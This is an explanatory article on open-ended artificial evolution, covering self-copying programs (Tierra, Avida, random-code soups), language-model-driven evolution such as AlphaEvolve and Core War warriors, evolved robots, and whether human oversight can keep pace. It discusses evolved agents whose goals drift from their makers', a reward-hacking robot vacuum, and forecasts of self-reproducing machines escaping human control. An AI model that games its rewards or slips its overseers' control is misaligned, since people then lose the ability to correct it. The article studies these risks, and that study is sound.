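# Open-ended artificial evolution: human control and the values of evolved agents

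## What open-ended artificial evolution is

Artificial evolution is evolution among things that people made. Programs or machines copy themselves, the copies differ slightly from their parents and pass those differences on, and some variants leave more copies than others. The process is open-ended if it keeps producing new kinds of agents instead of settling on a final form. Researchers in artificial life, a field that studies lifelike processes in software, hardware and chemistry, have built self-copying programs since the 1950s, partly to find out how biological evolution produces so many new forms. Even before then, people asked whether they could still guide such a process if it ran much faster than they can deliberate, and what values its products would have, especially toward the people who started it.

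### Copying, heredity, variation and selection

The usual conditions for evolution by natural selection come from the biologist Richard Lewontin. His 1970 version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* reproduces, lists three: individuals in a population differ; the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce; and fitness is heritable, so that prolific parents tend to have prolific offspring. None of these conditions mentions cells or genes, and a self-copying program can meet all three.

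Suppose a computer's memory has room for 100 copies of a small program. In each generation, every program writes its offspring, and then the system erases the parents and enough randomly chosen offspring to leave 100 programs. Ninety-nine of the programs are type B and write two offspring each. The other program is type A. A copying error deleted a redundant instruction from its code, so it runs faster and writes three offspring, which inherit the shorter code.

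Fitness, in the University of British Columbia's lecture notes *Selection*, is the number of offspring an individual can expect to produce. Setting B's fitness to 1 gives A a relative fitness w of 3/2, or 1.5. If A makes up a share p of the population now, its share in the next generation is

p′ = p·w / w̄, with w̄ = p·w + (1 − p)

where w̄ is the mean fitness of the whole population. At the start p is 0.01, so w̄ is 1.005 and p′ comes to 0.015/1.005, or about 0.0149. Repeating the step gives:

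| Generation | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of type A | 1% | 1.5% | 7.1% | 36.8% | 81.6% | 97.1% |

These are averages. The random cull has about an even chance of removing each of type A's first three offspring, so the lineage (the agents that descend from A and share its heritable traits) dies out in its first generation about one time in eight.

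LibreTexts' *One-Locus Models of Selection* shows that the speed of A's takeover depends only on the ratio of the two fitnesses. If a shortage cut the programs to 0.9 and 0.6 offspring each, A would take over on the same schedule while the population shrank. The chapter's example is a macaque with an HIV-like virus. The viral load dropped under an antiretroviral drug, then rebounded as a resistant mutant went from undetectable in week 13 to the entire virus population by week 20.

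Given enough time, a variant with a small fitness advantage can take over a population. If it starts as a single copy in a population of N and has a fitness advantage s, the takeover lasts about (2/s)·ln N generations. For a 1 percent advantage in a population of a million, that is about 2,800 generations. Whether this takes hours or centuries depends on how long a generation lasts.

Without heredity, A's advantage in the table would end after the first step. If A had written three offspring only because the processor was idle, those offspring would carry ordinary code and write two each.

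Lewontin's conditions have known counterexamples, and one of them matters for software. In a case from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two types leave the same average number of offspring, but the population still evolves because one type does so in half the time. Similarly, a program that copies itself twice a minute will crowd out one that copies itself once a minute, so the fitness of programs has to be measured by how many copies they make in the same period.

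The formula has no term for a program's usefulness, its harmlessness or the purpose someone wrote it for, so these affect the result only if they change w.

Today's AI systems have versions of each ingredient of evolution. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) looks for them in both the model and the software around it. An agent may start new instances of itself, which is copying. It may pass its prompts, memories and tools on to those instances, which is heredity, and rewrite them along the way, which is variation. Selection then comes from benchmarks, users' attention and sales. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) makes a similar case for whole families of models, which spread through deployment, vary through training and compete for computing power and capital. None of this requires a system to want to reproduce. People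 still have considerable influence over which systems spread, as Lo and Zhao acknowledge.

### What "open-ended" adds

In the example with two programs, once A fills the memory, p′ equals p in every later generation until another mutation occurs. Even with a steady supply of mutations, the population may evolve only as far as the shortest program that can still copy itself, and then stop changing. *On Creativity and Open-Endedness* (2024) quotes a 1999 definition by the artificial-life researcher Tim Taylor, in which the components of an open-ended system keep evolving new forms "rather than grinding to a halt" at some optimal or stable position. Biological evolution, the model case, has produced new forms for about four billion years and, as far as anyone knows, still does.

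Beyond that point, researchers disagree. Packard, Bedau and colleagues (2019), in *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution*, report that a workshop in York concluded there is no single test, because a system can be open-ended in several ways. It may keep producing new adaptations or new kinds of entities, keep growing more complex, or go through "major transitions", in which formerly independent reproducers become parts of a larger whole that reproduces as a unit. "New" is hard to define. Hintze's model, which they include in their survey, generates different entities without end, but the entities are statistically much alike. Packard and colleagues call this diversity trivial and ask for *interesting* novelty, though they admit that "interesting" is vague and subjective.

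One solution is to define open-endedness relative to an observer. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes et al., 2024) illustrates this with a student who reads a rival laboratory's papers in order. The series is novel if a more surprising paper always comes later, whichever one the student has reached. It is learnable if the earlier papers help the student predict the next one. An open-ended process has to be both. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) points out that this rules out television noise, which is unpredictable but gives the viewer nothing to learn.

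Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning Problems for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, require only that, at any time, something new to the observer is still to come. Read literally, this means the process never ends, so a finite experiment can show that a system has not yet stopped producing novelty but cannot prove that it is open-ended.

*TerraLingua* (2026) traces the disagreement to a problem with most definitions. They require researchers to specify in advance what they will count, but an open-ended system produces novelty along dimensions that nobody could fully foresee. In June 2026, *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026) stated that the field still had no rigorous definition.

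Questions about control and values probably don't require an agreed definition of open-endedness. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) sets a modest target that is enough here, which is that the system keeps generating new structures or behaviours, not necessarily more complex ones, without settling into a fixed state or a cycle. Anyone who starts such a process cannot list in advance the agents it will produce. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) ask whether people can constrain such a search at all, since a subtle change to its starting conditions may affect everything that follows. But they allow that there may be regularities at a higher level. For example, it might be possible to predict that parasites will appear, but not which ones.

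### Who controls the copying

Agents in digital evolution are programs, so copying one takes some memory and processor time, whereas copying a physical agent requires parts that somebody or something has to supply. In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine surrounded by spare parts could build a copy of itself from a stored description. Farmer and Belin (1990), in *Artificial Life*, recount this design and a later NASA study, which concluded that 100 metric tons of equipment on the Moon would be enough to start a self-copying aluminium mine.

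Machines can copy themselves without evolving. Taylor and Dorin (2020), in *Rise of the Self-Replicators*, use the term "maker-replicators" for machines that multiply so that more of them can mine or manufacture. Engineers who work on these machines usually regard evolution as a danger to design out, since the machines might develop abilities that nobody planned. Eiben and colleagues (2012), in *Embodied Artificial Evolution*, instead describe a system that is meant to evolve, in which physical objects themselves reproduce and undergo selection.

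Physical reproduction is in one respect easier to supervise than digital reproduction, because robots have to be built somewhere, whereas a program can reproduce on any computer that will run it. *Robot Evolution* (2021) suggests confining robot reproduction to a single centre with 3D printers and automated assembly. The staff could count the robots, limit how many they build in a day, test each new one before its release and, if necessary, shut the centre down.

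The robot centre is an example of what *Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) calls a "breeder" scenario, in which humans control reproduction and set the selection criterion (the score or rule that determines which agents reproduce). In an "ecosystem" scenario, selection arises from an open environment and no one controls reproduction. Müller and colleagues worry about this second kind.

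Farmer and Belin describe two early programs that differ in whether a person does the selecting. Richard Dawkins's "biomorphs" are branching line drawings whose shapes depend on a few simple genes. The computer produces mutated copies, and a person picks the ones they find pleasing to be the next parents. VENUS, a simulation by Steen Rasmussen and others, has no human selection. Mutating programs share a memory in which every location receives a steady supply of resources, and a program can run only where enough has accumulated. When the researchers supplied plenty of resources, primitive programs that copy and split appeared on their own from starting conditions that were random but structured.

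VENUS's programs, however, ran in a specialised environment from which they could not reach the computer's operating system. The researchers contained the process but did not choose which programs reproduced. Containment is different from control of reproduction, which in the breeder scenario means deciding which agents reproduce, how often and with what changes.

Animal breeders know this distinction as domestication. By the second half of the nineteenth century, according to *The concepts of “domestication” and “artificial selection”* (2026), a domesticated species was defined by human control over its reproduction. The philosopher Maarten Boudry applies the comparison to AI in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026). He argues that selection alone does not make AI systems selfish or dangerous, and that the outcome depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction.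 Dog breeders, for example, select for docility, but no breeder controls selection in a feral population.

Many cases fall in between. A laboratory might own every machine on which its agents run, let them compete without scoring them, and copy the survivors. Another might design a careful scoring rule but leave the copying to an automated system that nobody monitors. Markets are hard to classify because no single person decides which AI products multiply, yet each purchase involves somebody's judgement. Boudry and his co-author Simon Friederich think these judgements keep even ruthless commercial competition closer to domestication than to evolution in the wild, or at least that nobody has shown otherwise.

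### What the experimenter wants, what the process rewards, what the agent wants

A breeder with complete control of reproduction may still end up with agents whose goals differ from the breeder's. Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish three levels of goals. The *ideal objective* is what the experimenter has in mind, including the usually unstated wish that nobody is harmed. The *explicit incentives* are what the algorithm actually rewards. *Agent incentives*, or values in ordinary language, are what a resulting agent itself pursues, if it is the kind of agent that learns and pursues things. The type A program had no values and spread because its code was short.

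The first gap is between what the experimenter wants and what the system rewards. Ecoffet and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded for collecting dirt, and so learns to puncture its own bag and collect the same dirt forever. In ordinary machine learning, the reward is at least meant to capture the objective, but open-ended search is less direct. Someone who hopes for general intelligence might build a world that rewards only survival and reproduction, guessing that these pressures will produce creative results, including intelligence.

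An agent's goals can also differ from the reward that shaped it, as human evolution shows. Suppose biological evolution had been someone's project to produce beneficial general intelligence, with survival and reproduction as the explicit incentive. It produced creatures with hunger and sexual desire, proxies that led to surviving offspring in the environment where they evolved. These proxies persisted when the environment changed. In rich countries, more people now die of obesity or drug addiction than of starvation, and birth control lets people satisfy sexual desire without reproducing.

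Ecoffet and colleagues see a possible benefit in this. Human reason evolved because it helped people reproduce, but people can also use it to question the desires they inherited. Much of what they value on reflection (the paper mentions love, justice and creativity) would disappear if everyone tried to maximise offspring. An experimenter might therefore want agents to outgrow the incentives of the search that made them, but agents can do so without coming any closer to what the experimenter hoped for.

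### Where the two questions come from

The idea of machines that build machines is older than the theory of natural selection. *An Afterword to Rise of the Self-Replicators* (Taylor, 2023) recounts that in 1833 the German inventor John Adolphus Etzler proposed a workless society based on such machines and planned for their number to grow tenfold each year. Etzler did not imagine the machines evolving. That idea came after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. Within four years, Samuel Butler, who was living in New Zealand and later wrote the novel *Erewhon*, described it in a letter to a Christchurch newspaper.

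Butler's letter *Darwin Among the Machines* appeared in *The Press* on 13 June 1863, signed "Cellarius". He observed that usefulness to humans does for machines what natural selection does for plants and animals, which is essentially the breeder scenario. He still expected machines to become humanity's successors, and humans to become to them what horses and dogs are to humans. He thought it reasonable to suppose that "the machines will treat us kindly", since they would depend on people to feed them, repair them and bring their young into the world.

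Butler acknowledged that his argument holds only while machines depend on people to reproduce. He thought they might develop reproductive organs of their own, because helping them do so would suit their owners. After promising kindness, Butler then calls for war to the death and the destruction of every machine, and adds that if this is impossible, human servitude has already begun. It is unclear how much of this satire he meant seriously, but Lo and Zhao have now tested its conjecture about dependence in a formal model.

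The other starting point is an essay by the physicist Doyne Farmer and the lawyer Alletta Belin, written in 1990 for a symposium in honour of the physicist Murray Gell-Mann and published in 1991. Farmer and Belin forecast that a new class of organisms, at first designed by humans but able to reproduce and evolve, would probably emerge within fifty to a hundred years, between about 2040 and 2090. They considered this unavoidable because it would be profitable. They also expected the change to be extremely rapid, because artificial organisms would reproduce under "at least partial conscious control", whereas biological parents cannot use their genes to pass on what they have learned. In their illustration, a giraffe that wants a longer neck engineers one for its offspring. Humans would do the engineering at first, but the organisms could later take over the engineering of their own genomes.

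Farmer and Belin wanted people to act early because of that handover. Humans would, at least at first, shape the form and innate drives of artificial organisms, which might turn out anywhere from cold and malevolent to wiser than their makers. They feared military uses most. They warned that once self-reproducing war machines exist, a society that changes its mind may no longer be able to dismantle them, and that a war between such machines could leave behind a generation even more hostile than the humans who built the first ones.

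## What artificial evolution has produced so far

When Farmer and Belin wrote their forecast, they thought the central problem was brittleness. Almost any random change to a working program in an ordinary machine language breaks it, so a program that copies itself with errors produces mostly copies that don't work. The biologist Thomas Ray avoided much of this problem by designing a computer language specifically for mutation. His system, Tierra (Spanish for "Earth"), was one of the first in which self-copying programs evolved a varied ecology.

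### Programs that copy themselves

*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes a virtual computer with a language of only 32 instructions. Programs refer to places in memory by pattern instead of by numerical address. For example, a jump followed by the pattern 0001 leads to the nearest stretch of code marked 1110. Ray borrowed the idea from molecules, which bind when their shapes fit together. As a side effect, the nearest matching pattern may belong to a different program, which turned out to matter a lot.

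Ray wrote the first program, the "ancestor", by hand. It has 80 instructions and only reproduces. It finds its own beginning and end, calculates its size from their addresses, requests a block of memory that large, copies itself there one instruction at a time and splits off the copy as a separate program. Each copy takes a little over 800 processor steps. Once about 375 programs fill the memory, a routine called the reaper starts deleting them, beginning with the old and error-prone ones. Variation comes mainly from copying errors, about one flipped bit per 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. Nobody scores the programs, but those that copy themselves faster or with fewer errors leave more descendants.

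Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions of a run. In the case that Ray analysed, a single flipped bit turned the marker for the start of the copy routine into the marker for the end of the program. The mutant measured itself as 45 instructions long and copied only those, so its offspring had no copy routine. But programs in Tierra can read and execute each other's code, although they can't overwrite it. When the 45-instruction offspring searched for a copy routine, it found a neighbour's and used that.

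Some programs of 79 instructions were resistant to this parasite, but a parasite of 51 instructions got past the resistance. Hyper-parasites evolved next. When a parasite runs a hyper-parasite's copy routine, the routine never returns control, and the parasite's processor copies the hyper-parasite from then on. The hyper-parasites drove the parasites extinct, which left a population of close relatives. Programs of 61 instructions that could reproduce only next to neighbours like themselves then evolved in this population. Later, a cheat of 27 instructions evolved that sat between two such neighbours and captured the processor as it passed from one to the other.

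Ray's software ran for several days and saved more than 29,000 self-copying genotypes in over 300 sizes. According to the University of Delaware's Messenger, the smallest program that evolved had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times faster than the ancestor.

Tierra is an ecosystem scenario inside a container. Ray used a virtual computer partly because evolution in real machine code might produce viruses that keep changing and so are hard to eradicate. He also cites the theorist Peter Cariani's warning that devices that evolve their own criteria of success would be of little use to people, because those criteria might drift from human ones. Tierra's programs are far too simple to have values, but they illustrate the drift, since Ray supplied a program that copies itself and evolution produced programs that use each other's code to copy themselves.

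Avida, a later platform, keeps the self-copying and adds rewards that the researchers choose. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) started each population with 3,600 identical programs of 50 instructions. These programs could reproduce but could not perform any of nine logic functions on strings of bits. A program that evolved one of the functions had its processor time multiplied, by 2 for the easiest and by 32 for the hardest, EQU, which compares two strings and outputs a 1 wherever they match. The factors multiply together, so a program that performs all nine functions gets 2²⁵, or about 34 million, times as much processor time as an equally long program that performs none. The researchers' rewards therefore largely determine which programs get enough processor time to copy themselves.

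EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations when simpler functions were also rewarded. When only EQU was rewarded, it evolved in none of 50 populations, even though more genotypes arose in them. But no particular simpler function was necessary. Lenski and colleagues removed the rewards for one or two simpler functions at a time, in 36 combinations, and EQU still evolved in 124 of 360 populations.

They also traced one successful lineage mutation by mutation. EQU appeared at the 111th step, in a program of 60 instructions. Replacing any one of 35 of those instructions with a blank destroyed EQU, and 22 of the 35 were also necessary for simpler functions. The mutation at the 110th step had knocked out one of the simplest functions and cut the program's fitness by more than half. EQU depended on that harmful mutation, because it disappeared when the researchers reversed the mutation. Someone monitoring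 this population for promising variants would probably have discarded the parent of the first program in the lineage to perform EQU.

### Replicators from random code

Ray and the Avida team both began with a program that could already copy itself. Others have looked for self-copying that nobody designed, including Nils Barricelli, who used populations of simple interacting elements early in the history of computing, and Andrew Pargellis, who used a system called Amoeba in the 1990s. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) treats their work as a forerunner of the best-known recent experiment, by a team at Google.

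*Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) describes a "soup" of 131,072 strings, each starting as 64 random bytes. The system reads the bytes as code in a minimal language with ten instructions, so most bytes do nothing. It does not score or reward programs. In each round, or epoch, it pairs the strings at random, joins each pair end to end, runs the result as one program and cuts it in two again. Code and data share the same space, so a program can overwrite itself and its partner.

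In 40 percent of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs took over the soup within 16,000 epochs. Background mutation was not necessary, since about half of the runs in a variant without it, and with a fixed sequence of pairings, also ended in a takeover. Only 3 of 1,000 runs had a takeover within the first 128 epochs, so replicators were rarely present at the start. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arise mostly because programs modify themselves and each other.

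Two years later, a team with some of the same members found a flaw in this reasoning. The original experiment could detect replicators only once they had taken over, so it could not separate their first appearance from their spread. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a detector for single replicators. It runs a program repeatedly next to random noise and checks whether the copies of copies still match the original. They then compared the soup with plain random sampling:

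| Source of the programs | Programs tested before the first replicator, on average |
| --- | --- |
| Interaction in the soup | 5,000,000 |
| Random bytes | 29,000,000 |
| Random bytes, in the proportions that the soup writes shortly before a takeover | 1,700,000 |
| Random bytes, about half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the byte 64 counted among the instructions | 94,000 |

The byte 64 helps because it can place the reading and writing positions exactly one program length apart. The soup is better than naive sampling at producing replicators by a factor of about six, but worse than any sampling with a sensible mix of bytes. Interaction lets replicators spread, which they could not do if programs were unable to write to one another. When Knierim and colleagues blocked programs from assembling longer copied fragments out of shorter ones, replicators still appeared but no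 longer took over.

The choice of language matters more than either mechanism. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also tried a version of the language Forth in which a single byte can copy itself, and replicators took over almost every run within 1,000 epochs. In SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, the shortest replicator they could write was 60 bytes long, or 25 in a modified version. Neither version produced a replicator in billions of executions, although a hand-written one often took over when they added it. A particular string of 25 bytes turns up at random about once in 10⁶⁰ tries, and though many different strings might work, there are evidently too few for one to be likely to appear by chance. The team has no general theory of which languages allow replicators to arise, but the best clue so far is the length of the shortest replicator.

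### Language models as the source of mutations

All of these systems mutate programs at random. Since about 2022, researchers have increasingly let a large language model propose the changes. Because the model was trained on a great deal of code, many of its edits produce programs that at least run, whereas random edits to code in ordinary programming languages usually break it.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) is the most prominent example. The system keeps a population of programs, each a candidate solution to the same problem. In the loop that *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes, a language model rewrites some of the better programs, and an evaluator, usually supplied by the user, scores the results. In the version that *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) uses, only correct programs with top scores go back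 into the population. One early result was a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method requires.

This is almost exactly the breeder scenario, because the programs do not copy themselves and a person writes the problem statement, the starting program and usually the score. That work is difficult. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) followed experts using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, who spent many months finding out which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions. Since July 2026, any Google Cloud customer has been able to pay to run such a search, as Zhong Junbo reported for the Chinese technology site IT168.

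In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) wanted to evolve programs toward a changing goal rather than a fixed score. They used Core War, a programming game from 1984 in which short programs called warriors fight inside a simulated memory of typically 8,000 cells. A warrior wins by making its opponents execute an instruction that crashes them. It can scatter such instructions across the memory, copy itself to many places or scan for enemies before attacking.

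In each round of the method, a language model (GPT-4.1 mini, a small model even at release) writes and rewrites warriors to find one that does well against the winners of all earlier rounds. Fitness rewards both survival and killing. A battle between N warriors awards N points at a constant rate, split equally at each moment among the warriors still alive. If one of two warriors dies halfway through, the survivor ends with 1.5 points and the other with 0.5.

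Within a round, the algorithm sorts warriors into a grid by how many processes they start and how much memory they touch. A new warrior competes only with the warrior already in its cell. This preserves odd designs that are mediocre now but may lead to better ones, and the search did much worse without it. Lenski and colleagues traced a lineage in which a harmful mutation came just before the breakthrough, which suggests why such protection might help.

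Kumar and colleagues first ran one round of evolution against each of 294 warriors written by people. Without evolution, a warrior from the language model beat 1.7 percent of them on average. Evolution produced a set of specialists that together beat 89.1 percent and beat or tied 96.3 percent, though a typical specialist alone beat or tied only 27.9 percent. Over many rounds, the warriors became more general. One of the best beat about 80 percent of the human-written warriors by itself, without having trained against most of them.

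By late 2026, several groups were evolving systems closer to agents. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) places these systems in a line that runs from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code and tests the result, to Hyperagents, which can also change the procedure for making changes. *Habitats* (November 2026) evolves objectives. One language model uses data on which objectives survive and how diverse the population is to choose parent objectives and propose changes to them. Another turns the proposal into an executable reward, on which agents then train. The method produced varied behaviour in a card game environment and three control tasks, and the agents adapted quickly to objectives that were not used in the evolution. The objectives themselves vary and are inherited, so selection acts directly on what an agent's training rewards.

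### Robots

Building the offspring is the expensive step in evolving robots, so most researchers run the evolution in simulation and build only the winners. Hod Lipson and Jordan Pollack did this in *Automatic Design and Manufacture of Robotic Lifeforms* (2000). Their genomes described robots made of bars, motors and simple neural circuits. Mutations changed, added or removed these parts, and selection favored the robots that crawled farthest in simulation. A 3D printer made the bodies of a few winners, and people inserted the motors. The physical robots crawled, but some covered much less ground than their simulated versions.

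Luzius Brodbeck, Simon Hauser and Fumiya Iida avoided that mismatch by not using a simulation. In *Morphological Evolution of Physical Robots through Model-Free Phenotype Development* (2015), a robot arm glued together small robots from one to five cubes, some of them motorised, and a camera recorded how far each one moved. An algorithm then bred the next ten designs from the better ones. After ten generations, the best robot was about twice as fast as the best of the first generation. Each run involved a hundred robots, fewer than the number of programs Tierra holds in memory at once.

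In *Real-World Evolution of Robot Morphologies* (2017), Milan Jelisavcic, Gusz Eiben and colleagues combined the genomes of two physical robots and built a child from the result. The whole population was three robots, counting the child, and people did the assembly. This demonstrated that the life cycle can be completed, but three robots are too few for selection to have any effect.

None of these robots makes another robot from raw materials. The closest machines do only part of the job. In *Self-Reproducing Machines* (2005), Victor Zykov and colleagues at Cornell University showed a stack of four motorised cubes that assembles a second stack in a few minutes, as long as someone keeps supplying finished cubes. The RepRap, an open-source 3D printer, prints roughly half of its own parts, not counting screws. Its motors and electronics come from factories, and its owner assembles it.

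The parts that robots cannot yet make for themselves are the hardest to make. A chip requires a supply chain that spans several countries, and a robot lineage that cannot make chips can grow only as fast as people sell it chips. For now, whoever supplies the components controls the reproduction of robots. NASA's self-copying lunar mine has been designed but not built.

### Whether any of these systems is open-ended

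A useful measure of open-ended evolution has to identify novelty that selection has kept. Counting new genotypes is not enough, because random mutation could supply them almost indefinitely. In Tierra, there are 32⁸⁰, or about 10¹²⁰, possible programs of 80 instructions.

Mark Bedau, Norman Packard and two colleagues proposed one in *A Comparison of Evolutionary Activity in Artificial Evolving Systems and in the Biosphere* (1997). Every genotype gets a counter that goes up by one for each time step in which the genotype exists. If aᵢ(t) is the counter of genotype i at time t, the total activity of the population is

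A(t) = Σ aᵢ(t)

summed over the D(t) genotypes then alive, and the mean activity is A(t)/D(t). A useful adaptation persists and builds up a high count, while a useless variant soon vanishes. Some variants persist by luck, so the researchers also run a "neutral shadow", a copy of the system with similar rates of birth, death and mutation in which chance alone decides who lives. Only activity beyond the shadow's level counts as adaptation.

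They applied the measure to the fossil record and to two artificial systems, one of them similar to Tierra. Activity kept rising in the fossil record but not in the artificial systems. Four years later, Alastair Channon reported that Geb, a simulated world of fighting and reproducing agents, passed a test of this type. It seems more likely that the test is too lenient than that Geb is open-ended. Activity statistics measure whether new variants persist, but they don't measure whether the variants are interestingly different. Packard and colleagues were still asking for a way to measure that in 2019.

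Other measures also have limits. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues track "high-order entropy", the variety of single bytes in the soup minus the soup's size after standard compression, both per byte. Random noise scores about zero because it does not compress, while a soup full of copies of one program scores high because it compresses very well. The measure can therefore detect a takeover but not later novelty, since a soup that stopped changing would keep its high score. A more recent approach uses an AI model as the observer. *Mechanism-Implementation Divergence in a Deployed LLM Agent Economy* (2026) recounts that Kumar and others used models trained on images and text to evaluate several kinds of simulation, from flocking birds to Conway's Game of Life. The result then depends on what the model can detect.

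Even without a perfect measure, it is fairly clear that the early systems levelled off. In Ray's longest runs, which lasted up to 2.86 billion instructions, programs about 80 instructions long dominated for a long time. Then, within one or two million instructions, the dominant programs jumped to between about 400 and 800 instructions long. One or two sizes would dominate for a while, then a chaotic period would follow and other sizes in the same range would take over. Ray did not see these populations settle at substantially larger sizes. In a different run, which he set to favour large programs, genomes grew past 23,000 instructions, but length is a poor sign of novelty.

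Copying errors are one reason for a ceiling. If each instruction has a probability u of being miscopied, a program of length L makes a perfect copy with probability (1 − u)^L, or about e^(−uL). At Tierra's error rates, the 80-instruction ancestor copies itself perfectly more than 90 percent of the time. A 1,400-instruction program does so only about 25 to 57 percent of the time, before counting background mutations. Ray saw two populations die out soon after their dominant sizes reached the range of 700 to 1,400 instructions. He had left the mutation rate unchanged as the genomes grew, and he suspected that they had "melted". Longer genomes need more accurate copying, which Tierra's programs could not evolve because the operating system set the error rate.

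A second reason is that the programs ran out of things in their environment to adapt to. Tierra offers programs little besides processor time, uniform memory and one another. In Avida, the experiment by Lenski and colleagues rewarded only nine functions, and the lineage they traced had all nine by step 306 of 344.

Other evolving agents can create new problems for an agent to solve, at least for a time. In *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* (2014), Zaman, Meyer and colleagues removed Avida's extra rewards for difficult functions and added parasites. A parasite can infect a host only if both perform the same function, and it then takes 80 percent of the host's processor time. EQU evolved in 17 of 50 populations with parasites and in none of 50 without them.

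The parasites achieved this by keeping old abilities. Individual parasites often performed four or five functions, so a host could not escape by returning to one that its ancestors had abandoned. It had to find a new function, usually a harder one. To test whether the parasites' own evolution mattered, Zaman and colleagues froze the parasite population halfway through the run in one treatment. In another, they replayed the parasites' changes from an earlier run, so that the parasites varied but did not respond to the hosts. In both treatments, the hosts became more complex than hosts without parasites but less complex than hosts with coevolving parasites. This is good evidence that an arms race can replace a designer's list of rewards. The arms race does not remove Avida's ceiling, because the hosts could still evolve only the same nine functions.

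*Digital Red Queen* has an arms race and a much larger space of possible programs, but its evolution still slows down. Across 96 independent runs, the warriors' results against human designs became more alike with each round, and within a run they changed less from one round to the next. Kumar and colleagues expected some of the slowing, because a warrior in round 50 faces 50 opponents, 49 of which the previous winner also faced, so the task barely changes. They had not expected separate runs to converge on similar behaviour. The source code did not converge, so counting new programs would not have revealed that the warriors were coming to fight in much the same way.

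The convergence is weak, and according to the fitted curves, it would take an exponential number of rounds to complete. Training each warrior only against the latest winner could make the warriors change faster again, because the task changes completely every round. But warriors trained this way tend to go in circles, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Training against ten previous winners instead of one reduced the number of such cycles by 77 percent.

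Language models may also limit how far evolution can go. *Habitats* notes that selection and the model's writing habits reinforce each other and narrow the population, which is why its planner monitors diversity. The model's knowledge makes mutations far more likely to work, but it also pulls them toward what people have already written. This matters less for AlphaEvolve, because its users want a good answer to a fixed problem and can stop when they have one.

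*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* calls Hyperagents and a similar system "fully open-ended" because they can edit their own method of improvement. The evidence it mentions is better performance across several domains, which is not the same as continuing to produce novelty. *Conversable Complexity* (2026) suggests only that populations of language agents with memory and tools may show open-ended dynamics. That seems about right, since these systems are new, their runs are short compared with Ray's billions of instructions, and nobody has yet shown one that keeps producing new kinds of agents without slowing.

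As a next step, Kumar and colleagues propose letting many warriors evolve at once in a shared ecosystem, instead of adding one winner at a time to a fixed list. Opponents would then keep changing, so the task might not go stale as it does now. If the warriors also copied themselves, as Ray's programs did, the experimenters would no longer choose the parents.

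## How fast artificial evolution can run compared with human oversight

Experimenters who no longer choose which agents reproduce can still watch what evolves and step in, if evolution is slow enough. Its speed depends on how long a generation lasts, how strongly selection favours better variants, how many agents there are and how often a copy is better than its parent.

### How long a takeover lasts

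Take a variant that starts as one agent in a million and grows 10 percent faster per generation than the rest. The ratio of its numbers to everyone else's rises by a factor of 1.1 each generation. The variant makes up half the population when that ratio reaches 1, which takes

t = ln(1,000,000) / ln(1.1) ≈ 145 generations.

The same formula gives the times for weaker and stronger selection:

| Growth advantage | Generations to reach half | At one hour each | At three months each | At 25 years each |
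| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1,390 | 58 days | 350 years | 35,000 years |
| 10% | 145 | 6 days | 36 years | 3,600 years |
| 100% | 20 | 20 hours | 5 years | 500 years |

The last column shows roughly the human pace. The three-month column uses the fast end of an estimate by Lo and Zhao, who count one cycle of training and deployment as a generation in their model of humans and AI. They assume a cycle takes three months to a year and a human generation lasts 25 to 30 years, which gives 25 to 120 AI generations per human generation. Even at the fast end, a variant with a 10 percent advantage needs decades to spread.

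The one-hour column is more realistic for agents that pass on only prompts, code or notes, because a program can rewrite those without training a new model. About 219,000 one-hour generations fit into 25 years. So the estimate of 25 to 120 applies to the slowest-changing part of what an AI system inherits, and other parts could change much faster.

A single improved copy needs only 72 more generations to take over a population of a billion than a population of a million. But improvements appear sooner in the larger population. Suppose one copy in ten million carries the improvement. A population of a million then produces an improved copy every ten generations on average. If offspring numbers vary at random, only about one in six of these copies founds a lineage that survives its first generations, so the average wait for a successful one is nearly 60 generations. A population of a billion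 produces about a hundred improved copies every generation, so a successful one appears almost immediately.

Most random changes don't help. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* explains that mutations in von Neumann's self-copying machine leave it sterile if they damage the parts that do the copying, while changes to an extra part with some other function can pass to its offspring.

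### Improvements that don't wait for chance

Farmer and Belin expected artificial evolution to be fast because it would be "Lamarckian", after the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who believed that animals inherit traits their parents developed during life. Animals mostly don't, but human culture works this way. People teach what they have learned and invent things on purpose, which took them to the Moon in perhaps fifty thousand years. Farmer and Belin thought the human brain limits how far culture can go, since it can absorb only so much of what a culture produces. If organisms could redesign their own offspring, that limit would no longer be fixed.

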